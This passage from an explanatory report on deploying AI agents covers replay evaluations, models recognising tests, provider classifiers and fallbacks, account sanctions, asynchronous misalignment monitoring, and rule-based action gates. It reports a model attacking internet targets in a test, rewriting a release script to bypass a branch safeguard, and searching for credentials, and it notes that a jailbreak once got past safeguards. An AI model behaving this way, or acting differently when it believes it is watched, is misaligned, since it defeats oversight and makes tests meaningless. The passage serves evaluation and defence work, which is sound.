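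Replay cannot reliably detect very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The previous section gives the sample sizes needed to rule out rare failures. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the dangerous prefixes and correcting for this in the calculation. That would still miss failures that depend on a new feature, since nobody could have used it in the old conversations.

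### When a model can recognise a test

Another advantage of replay over handwritten tests is that the conversations look real. Models can often recognise a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways on GPT-5.2. They had a separate copy of the model classify each finished conversation as a test or real use. They had other copies search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

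| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the conversation a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning considers grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 61.9% to 76.0% |

The detector also labelled nearly every run of the capability tests as a test, including those from a well-known set of programming tasks. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its false alarms on real conversations mostly involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The detector labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, and all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values for real use.

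This matters because an offline evaluation can predict failures in production only if the model behaves the same way in both. Suppose the airline's agent always checks the insurance when a conversation looks like a test, but skips the check for one real passenger in fifty. Running more of these tests would give a more precise estimate of how often the agent fails in tests, not how often it fails with real passengers.

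The detector's results show that a model can tell tests from real conversations when asked afterwards, with the whole transcript available. They don't show that the model taking the test changed its behaviour, because it may not have considered whether it was being tested, or may have done so and acted no differently. To demonstrate a change, a tester would need to add or remove the signs of a test while keeping the task the same.

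OpenAI reported in March 2026 that reasoning about being in a test had affected how often its o3 model misbehaved in alignment tests. During one part of o3's training, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. But such reasoning accompanied both good and bad behaviour. In one task, the model had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had earlier submitted in private. During training, it reasoned more and more about hidden checks, yet it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. A model can also guess wrongly about what a test rewards.

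A test can make a model look better or worse than it would in deployment. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* (2025), the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-5 reasoned about grading in 48% of samples. Apollo could not rule out that the model behaved better in the tests than it would in deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that may have made a model look worse. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment, and in 60 of 499 runs the model went after targets on the internet when its instructions did not say whether that was allowed. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked this out, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do to real targets. The institute was still investigating.

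### Replaying agents without touching live systems

Replaying a chat reply is fairly easy, but replaying an agent is harder because it may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which depends on the state of files, databases and websites at that moment. Running an untested model on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model stand in for the tools. When the candidate model calls a tool, the stand-in writes a plausible response. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate and GPT-5.4 as the stand-in. To make the responses realistic, they gave the stand-in several sources of information:

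- the original conversation, so that an identical call could get an identical answer, including any error that occurred at the time;
- a copy of the code as it was then, in which the stand-in could run commands;
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

As a test of realism, a judge model compared a real run with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would choose wrongly half the time. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it. The judge was also based on GPT-5.4, so it may have shared some of the stand-in's blind spots. In a more direct check, replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks produced rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones.

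OpenAI used the method again for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. On 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34, a user asked for an emergency production release from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed production releases only from the main branch, and Astra rewrote the release script to permit an exception. But Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did.

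These simulations were easier to recognise. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. When OpenAI removed every task on which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated awareness alone therefore does not explain Astra's better result, though a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

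Ordinary events may make a model suspect that it is in a simulation. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a reader asked what prompts this suspicion. The reply cited tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that someone has edited since the model last read it, which also happen in real use.

### What outsiders can check

As of December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the forecasts. A full replication would need a provider's private conversations, both to replay and to check the forecasts against. The closest public substitute is WildChat, a collection of one million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models.

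Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with three GPT-5-series models to predict failure rates. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using recent private data. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method is therefore accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

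WildChat is much less useful for predicting agents' failures. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that raw errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most tied to agents' work, such as misstating tool results. About two thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

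Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which some graders need to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding the reasoning from the grader increased the average error on the misalignment categories only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Public conversations allow comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge the answers. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this does little to rule out that bias.

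### What a deployer could copy

A company with its own logs can use much of the method. If the airline wants to move its agent to a new model, it could draw 10,000 passenger messages at random from the past month, regenerate the next step with both the old and new models, and count how often each one calls the cancellation function when it shouldn't. The sample has to be random. Complaints and known failures make a useful regression test, but like OpenAI's challenging prompts, they are a poor basis for estimating how often a failure happens.

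If the airline can restore a copy of its booking records from the time of each message, it can run the tool calls against that copy and may not need a language model to imitate its tools. The agent will then see the fares and insurance that were really on file. Removing passengers' personal details, such as names and booking references, would make lookups fail, but replacing them consistently with made-up ones would avoid this.

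Replaying the old model is worthwhile even though the airline already knows how it behaved. If the failure rate is 2% in the replay but 0.5% in the logs, the replay is unrealistic and the airline should fix it before trusting any forecast for the new model. The airline should also use last month's failure rate as a simple baseline forecast, and run the same graders again after the switch.

With 10,000 replays, a failure that affects one reply in 1,000 will turn up about ten times, give or take three, which is enough to notice a large increase. A failure that affects one reply in 100,000 will most likely not appear, so the airline still needs targeted tests for rare and serious failures, such as disclosing passport details.

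Replaying a single reply can miss failures that develop over several messages. Each prefix contains the old model's answers, so if that model had already told a passenger that the ticket was non-refundable, the new model would have the correct answer in its input. The airline could catch some of these failures by having a simulated passenger continue the conversation, as in τ-bench, though this would be somewhat less realistic. Failures under attack are harder to predict, because attackers will try things on the new model that nobody tried on the old one.

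## Blocking and monitoring by the model provider

After the airline puts its agent into production, the company that serves the model can still block a single request, restrict the user or customer who sent it, or stop an agent partway through a task. The provider uses different information for each intervention, and the airline's software receives each one in a different form. Providers change these controls often. For example, Anthropic made three substantial changes to the controls on its Claude Fable 5 model within two months of releasing it.

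### Classifiers on each request

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two are the same underlying model, but Anthropic gives Mythos only to vetted partners and puts extra safeguards on Fable so that anyone can use it. The most important safeguards are *safety classifiers*, smaller AI systems that examine each of Fable's requests and replies and can stop the exchange.

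Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the areas where the classifiers apply on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. In most of these areas, a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus line can answer the blocked request instead. This is called a *fallback*.

| Area | Examples | Fallback model | Does Anthropic charge for a block before any output? |
|---|---|---|---|
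| Offensive cybersecurity | Building exploits, malware or attack tools | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Biology | Virology, toxicology, drug design, molecular design | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Frontier language model development | Infrastructure for training across many machines, design of AI chips | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Extraction of reasoning | Asking the model to print its internal reasoning | None | Yes |

The charges are meant to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. Anthropic applies them in the areas where its classifiers raise the fewest false alarms, which suggests that cybersecurity classifiers block legitimate work more often. A further category, "general_harms", covers the rest of Anthropic's usage policy. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also have classifiers, so choosing a smaller model does not avoid them altogether.

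The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results, stored memories and material from connected services, so text the user never typed can cause a block. For example, if a passenger claims a refund under an insurance policy that covers illness and uploads a hospital letter with toxicology results, the letter could trigger the biology classifier. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent could cause a block, by accident or on purpose. If the text stays in the conversation, it can trigger the classifier again on the next message.

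The deployer's own instructions can also cause blocks. An airline that wants an audit record of why its agent approved each refund might add a "reasoning" field to the cancellation tool for the model to fill in. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists this kind of field as a common cause of reasoning-extraction blocks. Requests blocked in this category do not fall back to another model, so the airline has to change the tool. The airline could instead request a short explanation or the evidence behind the decision, which Anthropic allows.

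### What the deployer's software receives

Anthropic's own apps switch to Opus automatically, unless the user turns this off, and show a notice naming the model that answered. A company that uses Fable through the programming interface (API) has no fallback until it sets one up. Without one, the airline's software would receive a response with the stop reason "refusal" and, in most cases, a category such as "cyber" or "bio".

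This response is easy to mishandle because it has the HTTP status code 200, which normally means a request worked, and its content can be empty. An application that checks only for error codes could show the passenger a blank message. The category also matters because the same stop reason can appear when Fable itself declines a request. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* advises developers to use the category to tell which classifier caused a block.

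A deployer can set up the fallback in three ways. On Anthropic's own API and one version of its Google Cloud service, the deployer can have Anthropic's servers retry the request, either on the model Anthropic recommends for the category or on up to three models the deployer names. On other platforms, the deployer can retry the request with Anthropic's software library or its own code. Only a classifier's block triggers the server-side fallback, so the airline still gets an error if Fable is down or rate-limited. If the fallback model is overloaded, the airline gets the original refusal.

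The fallback also changes which model serves the customer. An airline that ran 1,000 clean test conversations on Fable has learned little about how often Opus 4.8 misapplies the cancellation rules. After a fallback, Anthropic's servers keep a record for about an hour of which model took over and usually send the rest of the conversation straight to it. An older model could therefore decide a refund several messages after a single blocked message about a hospital letter. Those later replies include the name of the model that wrote them but don't indicate that a switch occurred, so the airline should log the model's name with every reply. If the airline specifies the fallback models itself, it can test each of them first.

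A classifier can stop a response partway through, and Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output. On a streamed response, the fallback model receives the text that the first model had written but not its tool calls. If the airline's software runs each tool call as soon as it arrives, it might rebook a passenger before the classifier blocks the rest of the response, then rebook them again because the fallback model has no record of the first rebooking. Waiting for the complete response before running any tool calls avoids this but is slower.

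### The dispute over undisclosed degradation

A deployer who receives a refusal with a category at least knows that something happened. At Fable 5's launch, one safeguard could affect an answer without the user being told, though a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card disclosed that the safeguard existed.

The safeguard applied to requests about developing frontier language models. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Under that wording, Fable would keep answering, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations with "steering vectors", or using a version with a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated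 in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The average is small, but the effect on a few customers could have been large. If all of the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened about 30% of the answers they received. These organisations were probably heavier users than average, which would lower the share, but a laboratory working on training infrastructure could still have run into the safeguard frequently.

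Anthropic had separate reasons for restricting this work and for hiding the restriction. It worried that Fable would speed up work on powerful systems by other developers who lacked comparable safeguards, though its *System Card* (2026) says the company remained uncertain how severe that risk was. Using Claude to build competing models already broke Anthropic's terms of service, but the company expected the developers it worried about most to ignore the terms.

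Anthropic hid the safeguard mostly so that it could release the model sooner. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Attackers who see each block can keep rewording the request until one version gets through, whereas those who receive a mediocre answer don't know whether there was anything to get around. Anthropic could therefore target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, with very few false positives.

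Researchers objected within hours. The journalist Goldman (2026) collected the main criticisms in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere, which would widen its lead.

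Deliberately weakened answers are a practical problem for deployers because they look like ordinary bad ones. A company comparing Fable with a rival model could attribute the difference to Fable's ability. It could also spend days searching its own prompts and code for a nonexistent fault. If the provider visibly blocks a request instead, the company can appeal, switch models or rewrite the request.

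Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, and the company apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 (later Opus 5), and the API would return a reason. Anthropic warned that the change could mean more false positives for users. By September, however, it listed frontier model development among the areas with its lowest false positive rates, so any increase seems to have been manageable. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

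### How much legitimate work the classifiers block

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback at launch. This figure is an average across all kinds of users, so an airline would probably have seen fewer fallbacks than a security firm. It also reflects the June 2026 classifiers, which Anthropic soon changed.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it thinks are harmless. It sorts requests into clearly benign, ambiguous and clearly harmful, and sets the classifier to block the last two groups and part of the first, called the *safety margin*. If the classifier rates a slightly dangerous request as somewhat safer than it is, the request will usually still be blocked. A trick that makes requests look a little more innocent may also get an attacker answers only to requests within the margin, which are of little use for an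 attack. The drawback is that people with ordinary questions get blocked, and Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 larger than at any earlier launch.

These classifiers were hard to bypass in early tests. An outside partner sent Fable single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some disguised with 30 publicly known techniques, and Fable complied with none. Participants in a bug bounty programme, which pays people who find flaws, spent more than 1,000 hours on attempts without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute did make progress towards one in a short test.

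Then researchers at Amazon found a narrower way around the cybersecurity safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on both models on June 12, three days after their release. The order barred access for foreign nationals, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable became available again on July 1. A deployer whose product relied only on Fable would have been without its model for almost three weeks, even if neither it nor its users had done anything wrong.

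Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including some from other developers, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block other techniques. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. An airline's programmers could therefore have found Fable less useful in July than in June, though the model was the same.

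Anthropic relaxed Fable's biology classifier in August. It had launched the model with nearly all biology queries blocked because dangerous and beneficial work can be hard to tell apart. Scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril, for example, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The broad block let Anthropic release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise classifier.

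Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the block. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and described harmless uses in more detail. Internal and external experts commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests.

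In Anthropic's testing, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products. People asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology should notice the difference most, and doctors can get more help with clinical tasks. Fable still falls back when asked about virology, toxicology or molecular design, so Anthropic does not recommend it for professional biology research or drug development.

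The 85% is the reduction in all biology fallbacks. It doesn't measure how often the classifier wrongly blocks a request, and some of the remaining blocks are intentional. About harmful requests that get through, Anthropic says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers. The section on classifiers that decide whether to block explains how to calculate both error rates.

The change reached Anthropic's own apps and API on August 6 and was due to reach the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft later. For a time, two airlines using the same model through different clouds could have got different results from the same hospital letter. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

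### Account sanctions

A classifier judges one exchange at a time, perhaps with the preceding conversation. The provider can also count flagged requests over days or weeks and act against whoever keeps sending them. OpenAI introduced such a process for biological and chemical risks with GPT-5, and its documentation still describes it, with code examples for the newer GPT-6.1 Terra.

OpenAI sorts requests by level of risk. If requests from a customer's organisation repeatedly reach the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access to the model. The airline's assistant would then no longer answer anyone, including passengers who only want to choose a seat.

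To avoid this, a deployer can send the scrambled user codes mentioned earlier, which OpenAI calls *safety identifiers*. OpenAI can then act against one person, in two stages. It may first delay that person's replies. Applications normally display a reply as the model writes it, but OpenAI holds the text back while it runs more checks. The reply starts to appear only if the text passes. OpenAI suggests showing a loading symbol during the wait.

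When OpenAI is highly confident that someone has broken its policies, it blocks that person's identifier, and every later request with it returns an error. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock individual identifiers, so if the block was a mistake, the airline would need another way to serve the passenger, such as its telephone staff. The airline must also stop a blocked person from opening a new account.

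OpenAI does not require the identifiers. They do not carry over between its different APIs, so an application that handles text, images and live speech has to send the same identifier separately in each. If an airline's assistant works without a login and creates a new identifier for every visit, OpenAI cannot tell that repeated abuse comes from one person, and the organisation as a whole may again be at risk.

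Whether an organisation sends user identifiers matters most in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models that the company rates High or Critical for cyber risk. When suspicious activity exceeds its thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily suspend an entire organisation that has not sent identifiers. If the organisation has sent them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. The software receives an error with the code "cyber_policy". Suspensions apparently end after seven days, and a customer that thinks it has been wrongly restricted can contact OpenAI's support staff before then.

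OpenAI does not store requests from customers with "zero data retention". For these customers, it applies the account thresholds but can also reject individual suspicious requests as they happen, sometimes in the middle of a streamed reply.

Even without a suspension, one person's behaviour can slow down others who share an account. OpenAI runs additional checks on some requests to certain GPT-5.6 models. A single request about cybersecurity or biology can trigger a check. If an account has recently sent many risky-looking requests on these subjects, OpenAI may temporarily check every request from it to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, whatever the subject. A software company where a few engineers test for security holes could then see delays on unrelated work.

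In its coding tool Codex, OpenAI may offer to retry a delayed request with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model that isn't subject to these additional checks. This resembles Anthropic's fallback, but the user has to choose it, and OpenAI promises that this control will not switch models silently.

Both companies make exceptions for approved professionals. For example, a security firm can apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access programme, which reduces unnecessary blocks on authorised work. Approval applies to particular users and projects, and in workspaces that a company manages, the company cannot extend it to customers or third parties. A firm that gets access for its own analysts therefore can't assume that requests from a product it sells will also be blocked less often.

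### Monitoring agents as they work

Classifiers and sanctions mainly target people who misuse a model, but an agent can also do damage while working for someone with innocent intentions. OpenAI has a separate system for this, called misalignment monitoring, which it uses with its Astra models. The system checks whether an agent has correctly understood the user's instructions when the consequences could be serious, such as when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes.

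The monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions. That gives OpenAI an advantage over the airline, which usually can't see the full reasoning. If the model reasoned that a passenger "probably" wanted all three bookings cancelled, the monitor could detect the guess, but the airline's logs would contain only three valid tool calls.

What OpenAI can do about a problem depends on how the application connects to the model. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* distinguishes these cases:

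| How the application sends its requests | Does OpenAI monitor the agent? | Can OpenAI stop the conversation automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or compaction | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, with none of these | Yes, and it can send alerts | No |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

The three features in the first row help preserve a conversation's context between requests. Persisted reasoning carries the model's earlier reasoning forward, a WebSocket keeps a connection open, and compaction condenses a long conversation. These features let OpenAI recognise a new request as the continuation of a conversation it has flagged. Without them, each request arrives separately, and OpenAI cannot automatically block the next request in a flagged conversation.

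OpenAI's descriptions differ on the second row. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* mentions monitoring in the Responses API only when an application uses one of the three features. Until OpenAI resolves the difference, a deployer that uses none of these features would be wise not to count on alerts. An older application built on Chat Completions gets no misalignment monitoring under either description, though OpenAI's other safety checks still apply.

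The monitoring is asynchronous, meaning that it runs alongside the agent instead of holding up each step. Suppose an airline employee asks an agent to send a hotel the names of 40 stranded passengers, and the agent attaches a file that also contains their passport numbers. The events could unfold like this:

1. The model produces a tool call to send the email.
2. The airline's software receives the call and sends the email at once.
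3. OpenAI's monitor finishes reviewing the model's reasoning and the call, and flags a possible problem.
4. The software reports that the email has gone and asks the model for the next step.
5. OpenAI refuses the request and returns an error.

The hotel already has the passport numbers by the third step, and stopping the conversation does not undo the disclosure. If the agent was about to send similar emails to nine more hotels, the monitor's block could still prevent most of them. But for an action that does all its harm at once, the airline needs its own check between the first and second steps. OpenAI tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

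The application can recognise the stop from an HTTP 403 error with the code "misalignment_policy_violation". In a streamed reply, the error can arrive after some of the output. OpenAI instructs developers to stop sending out actions from that conversation, keep the records, and have the responsible person compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. Developers should not retry automatically, because a program that treats the error as a brief network fault could restart the action that caused concern.

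In ChatGPT, a user can sometimes review the finding and allow the agent to continue, but the API offers no general way to resume a stopped conversation. A stopped conversation could leave work half finished. For example, an agent might have cancelled a passenger's old flight but not yet booked the new one. The airline would need staff or software to find such cases and finish or reverse the changes.

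A deployer can also have OpenAI send alerts to the deployer's systems. Each alert contains only an identification number, which the deployer uses to look up the details. The details may include a general category of concern but not a transcript or full report, and the reason can be missing for zero-retention customers. They also show whether OpenAI registered a block. A registered block does not confirm that the agent stopped or that anyone undid its earlier actions, so the deployer has to check its own records for both.

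OpenAI warns that the monitor can flag legitimate activity and miss real problems, so a flag does not prove that the agent made a mistake. An airline that counted every alert as a failure would get a distorted failure rate. It would be a worse mistake to treat the absence of an alert as proof that the agent succeeded.

### Whose rules the provider enforces

The passenger in the earlier example wants to cancel an uninsured basic economy ticket three days after buying it. The request does not involve malware, viruses or building language models, so it is outside what Fable's classifiers are meant to block. OpenAI does not sanction accounts for this kind of activity either. Misalignment monitoring comes closest to covering the case, because cancelling a booking could count as a destructive change. But the monitor checks whether the agent understood the user's instructions, and the passenger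 did ask for a cancellation. An agent that wrongly grants the request follows those instructions and breaks only the airline's policy.

The provider may well have that policy in front of it, since the airline puts it in the system prompt. A monitor that read the prompt closely might notice the contradiction. Still, neither company offers these controls as a way to enforce its customers' refund rules, and the facts needed to apply them, such as the time of booking, are often in a database that the provider cannot query. (Deployers can write their own policies for moderation tools that they run themselves, which a later section covers.)

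OpenAI describes its own safeguards as separate from the checks developers should run, even in cybersecurity, where its controls are among the strictest. It tells developers whose agents can take sensitive actions to check each proposed tool call against the scope they have approved before running it, to pause ambiguous actions for a person to review, and to block actions when no review is available. For an airline, the approved scope would include which tickets the agent may cancel.

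The provider, however, can see requests across different companies' applications, which no deployer can do. For example, someone preparing a cyberattack might divide the work into twenty questions and put each one to a different company's assistant. Each company would see only one harmless-looking technical question, but if all twenty used models from the same provider, that provider would receive every question.

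Providers use this wider view. Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. A later section covers the consequences of this policy for deployers. Anthropic has also found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities by collecting its answers, which a company running a single application would have little chance of recognising. According to *Our commitment to community safety*, when OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. An airline can close a passenger's account with the airline, but not the same person's accounts elsewhere.

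A provider can also protect all its customers after a single discovery. Amazon's researchers found one technique for getting around Fable's safeguards, and less than three weeks later every deployer using Fable had a classifier that blocked the technique, without having to know about it or change any code. They all also had to accept extra false alarms in routine coding, whether or not anyone had tried the technique against their applications.

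If the twenty companies use several providers, no single provider receives all the questions. Even if they all use the same provider, the safety identifiers may not link the questions to one attacker. OpenAI suggests that deployers create these identifiers by hashing an email address or an internal customer number. Internal numbers differ between companies, so an attacker identified by them could appear as twenty unrelated people. The provider would then have to link the requests by their content or timing.

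This view is also most useful against misuse that providers already look for. If passengers find a phrase that gets the airline's agent to refund tickets it shouldn't, each conversation will look like ordinary customer service to the provider. The pattern will show up in the airline's refund records, where only the airline can find it.

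## Rules checked before an agent's action runs

Providers don't enforce an airline's refund rules, so the airline has to. The most direct way is to place a small program between the agent's tool call and the booking system. This *rule-based gate* takes the tool's name, the call's arguments and the recorded state, such as the contents of the booking database, and returns "allow" or "reject". It doesn't use a language model, so the same inputs always produce the same answer.

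For the cancellation tool, the gate could work as follows:

1. Look up the reservation named in the call.
2. If the passenger has already flown any part of the trip, reject.
3. If the passenger booked within the past 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, or the ticket is in business class, allow.
4. If the ticket has insurance that covers the stated reason, allow.
5. Otherwise, reject and tell the agent why.

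Our passenger, with a three-day-old basic economy ticket and no insurance, reaches the last step. The gate doesn't take the conversation as input, so a persuasive message can affect the result only through the stated reason in step 4, which the model supplies as an argument and the gate can't verify.

### A daily cap, payment by payment

Some rules depend on what the agent has already done. Suppose the airline lets its agent pay compensation, up to $1,000 a day for each passenger. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses a cap of this type as a running example. The gate keeps a total for each combination of recipient and day, and allows a payment only if

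total so far + new payment ≤ 1,000

| Proposed payment | Total so far | Sum tested | Decision | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $0 | $400 | Allow | $400 |
| $300 | $400 | $700 | Allow | $700 |
| $350 | $700 | $1,050 | Refuse | $700 |

The refused payment does not count towards the total, so the agent could still pay $300 that day. The $350 payment would have been allowed if it had been the first that day. A gate with no record of earlier calls could not enforce this rule.

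The gate needs a clock that the agent cannot change, or the agent could start a new "day" whenever it reached the limit. It also has to check and update the total in one operation. Otherwise, with $700 on record, two copies of the agent could propose payments of $200 and $250 at the same moment. Each would pass on its own, and the passenger would receive $1,150 in total. The gate enforces only the rule as written, so an agent tricked into paying $1,000 to each of fifty accounts would stay within a cap that applies per recipient.

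### Which rules a gate can enforce

The cap is what computer scientists call a *safety property*, a rule for which any violation shows up in a finite record of events and nothing later can undo it. Once a passenger has received $1,050 in one day, no later event can bring that day's total back within the cap. "Send nothing after the user revokes access" is also a safety property.

No finite history can prove that an agent broke the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed." If a payment went out in the morning and no confirmation has arrived by noon, or even a year later, the agent has not yet broken the rule, because the confirmation could still arrive.

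Schneider (2000) showed that a monitor limited to watching a program and stopping it can enforce only safety properties. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) described a more powerful monitor, the *edit automaton*, which can also hold back actions and insert them later. It can enforce the confirmation rule by keeping each payment in a buffer and releasing it only after the confirmation arrives.

An agent's gate often can't work this way, because it has to answer each tool call before the agent continues and can't take back an action it has allowed. Ray asks what such a gate can still enforce under two demands. It must never let a violation through, whatever the agent proposes, and it must never block or alter an action if the agent's whole sequence of actions follows the rule. Ray assumes here that the gate always gets true answers to its factual questions, such as whether a ticket has insurance.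 (Computer scientists call the imaginary source of such answers an *oracle*.)

Under that assumption, a gate can meet both demands if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has the kind of memory needed to distinguish acceptable histories from unacceptable ones. For the cap, that memory is a running total for each recipient and day.

One direction of the proof is simple. If the gate can detect every unacceptable history, it blocks any action that would produce one and allows all others. For the other direction, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then some endless history breaks the rule even though every finite beginning of it could have continued in a way that follows the rule. The gate has to allow each action in this history, because an agent that follows the rule might have produced the same actions up to that point. It therefore allows the whole violation.

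The payment rule illustrates this. Suppose one agent pays and then obtains a confirmation, while another pays and then does nothing. When each proposes its payment, the gate has the same information about both, so it has to give the same answer. If it allows the payment, the second agent spends the money without obtaining a confirmation. If it refuses, it blocks the first agent, which would have followed the rule. Ray proves that neither choosing at random nor substituting a different action helps.

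An airline can often get what it wants by replacing the rule with a safety property, such as "make no payment unless a confirmation is already on record" or "make no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". The second rule leaves at most one payment unconfirmed at a time. Alternatively, the agent could put payments in a queue that releases them on confirmation. The queue then serves as the edit automaton's buffer, because a payment can still be stopped after the agent proposes it.

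Adding a deadline, such as requiring confirmation within 24 hours, makes a violation visible in a finite history. But the gate can't make anyone confirm in time, so it could only raise an alarm. The same problem affects any rule about something the agent *must* do, such as paying a refund the airline owes.

### Analysing the rules in advance

As the airline adds rules, it might want a program that flags any that can never block anything, for example because they depend on a condition that never occurs. Ray proves that for some rule languages, no program can do this reliably. This is true of any language with two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero. Rules in such a language can imitate any computer program, so deciding whether a rule will ever fire is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide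 that.

The analysis becomes possible if the counters only go up, each belongs to a single key such as a recipient, and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Once a total has passed $1,000, its exact value no longer matters, so the analyser has a limited number of values to consider. A breach of the cap involves just one recipient, so the analyser can follow one and ignore the rest. Ray shows that the problem is then in the complexity class PSPACE, which means the memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the input, though the analysis could still take a very long time in the worst case.

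This restricted language can express caps, quotas, and rules that require a login before access or forbid sending anything after a user revokes permission. It cannot express a cap whose running total falls when a bank returns a payment, because it does not allow counters to decrease. The airline can still enforce such a cap, since checking one proposed payment is still simple arithmetic. It loses only the assurance that a tool can analyse the rules before they go into use.

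### Four conditions for a guarantee

A gate is guaranteed to prevent a forbidden action only if every route to the action passes through the gate, the recorded state is accurate, the rule is correct, and a failure of the gate blocks the action.

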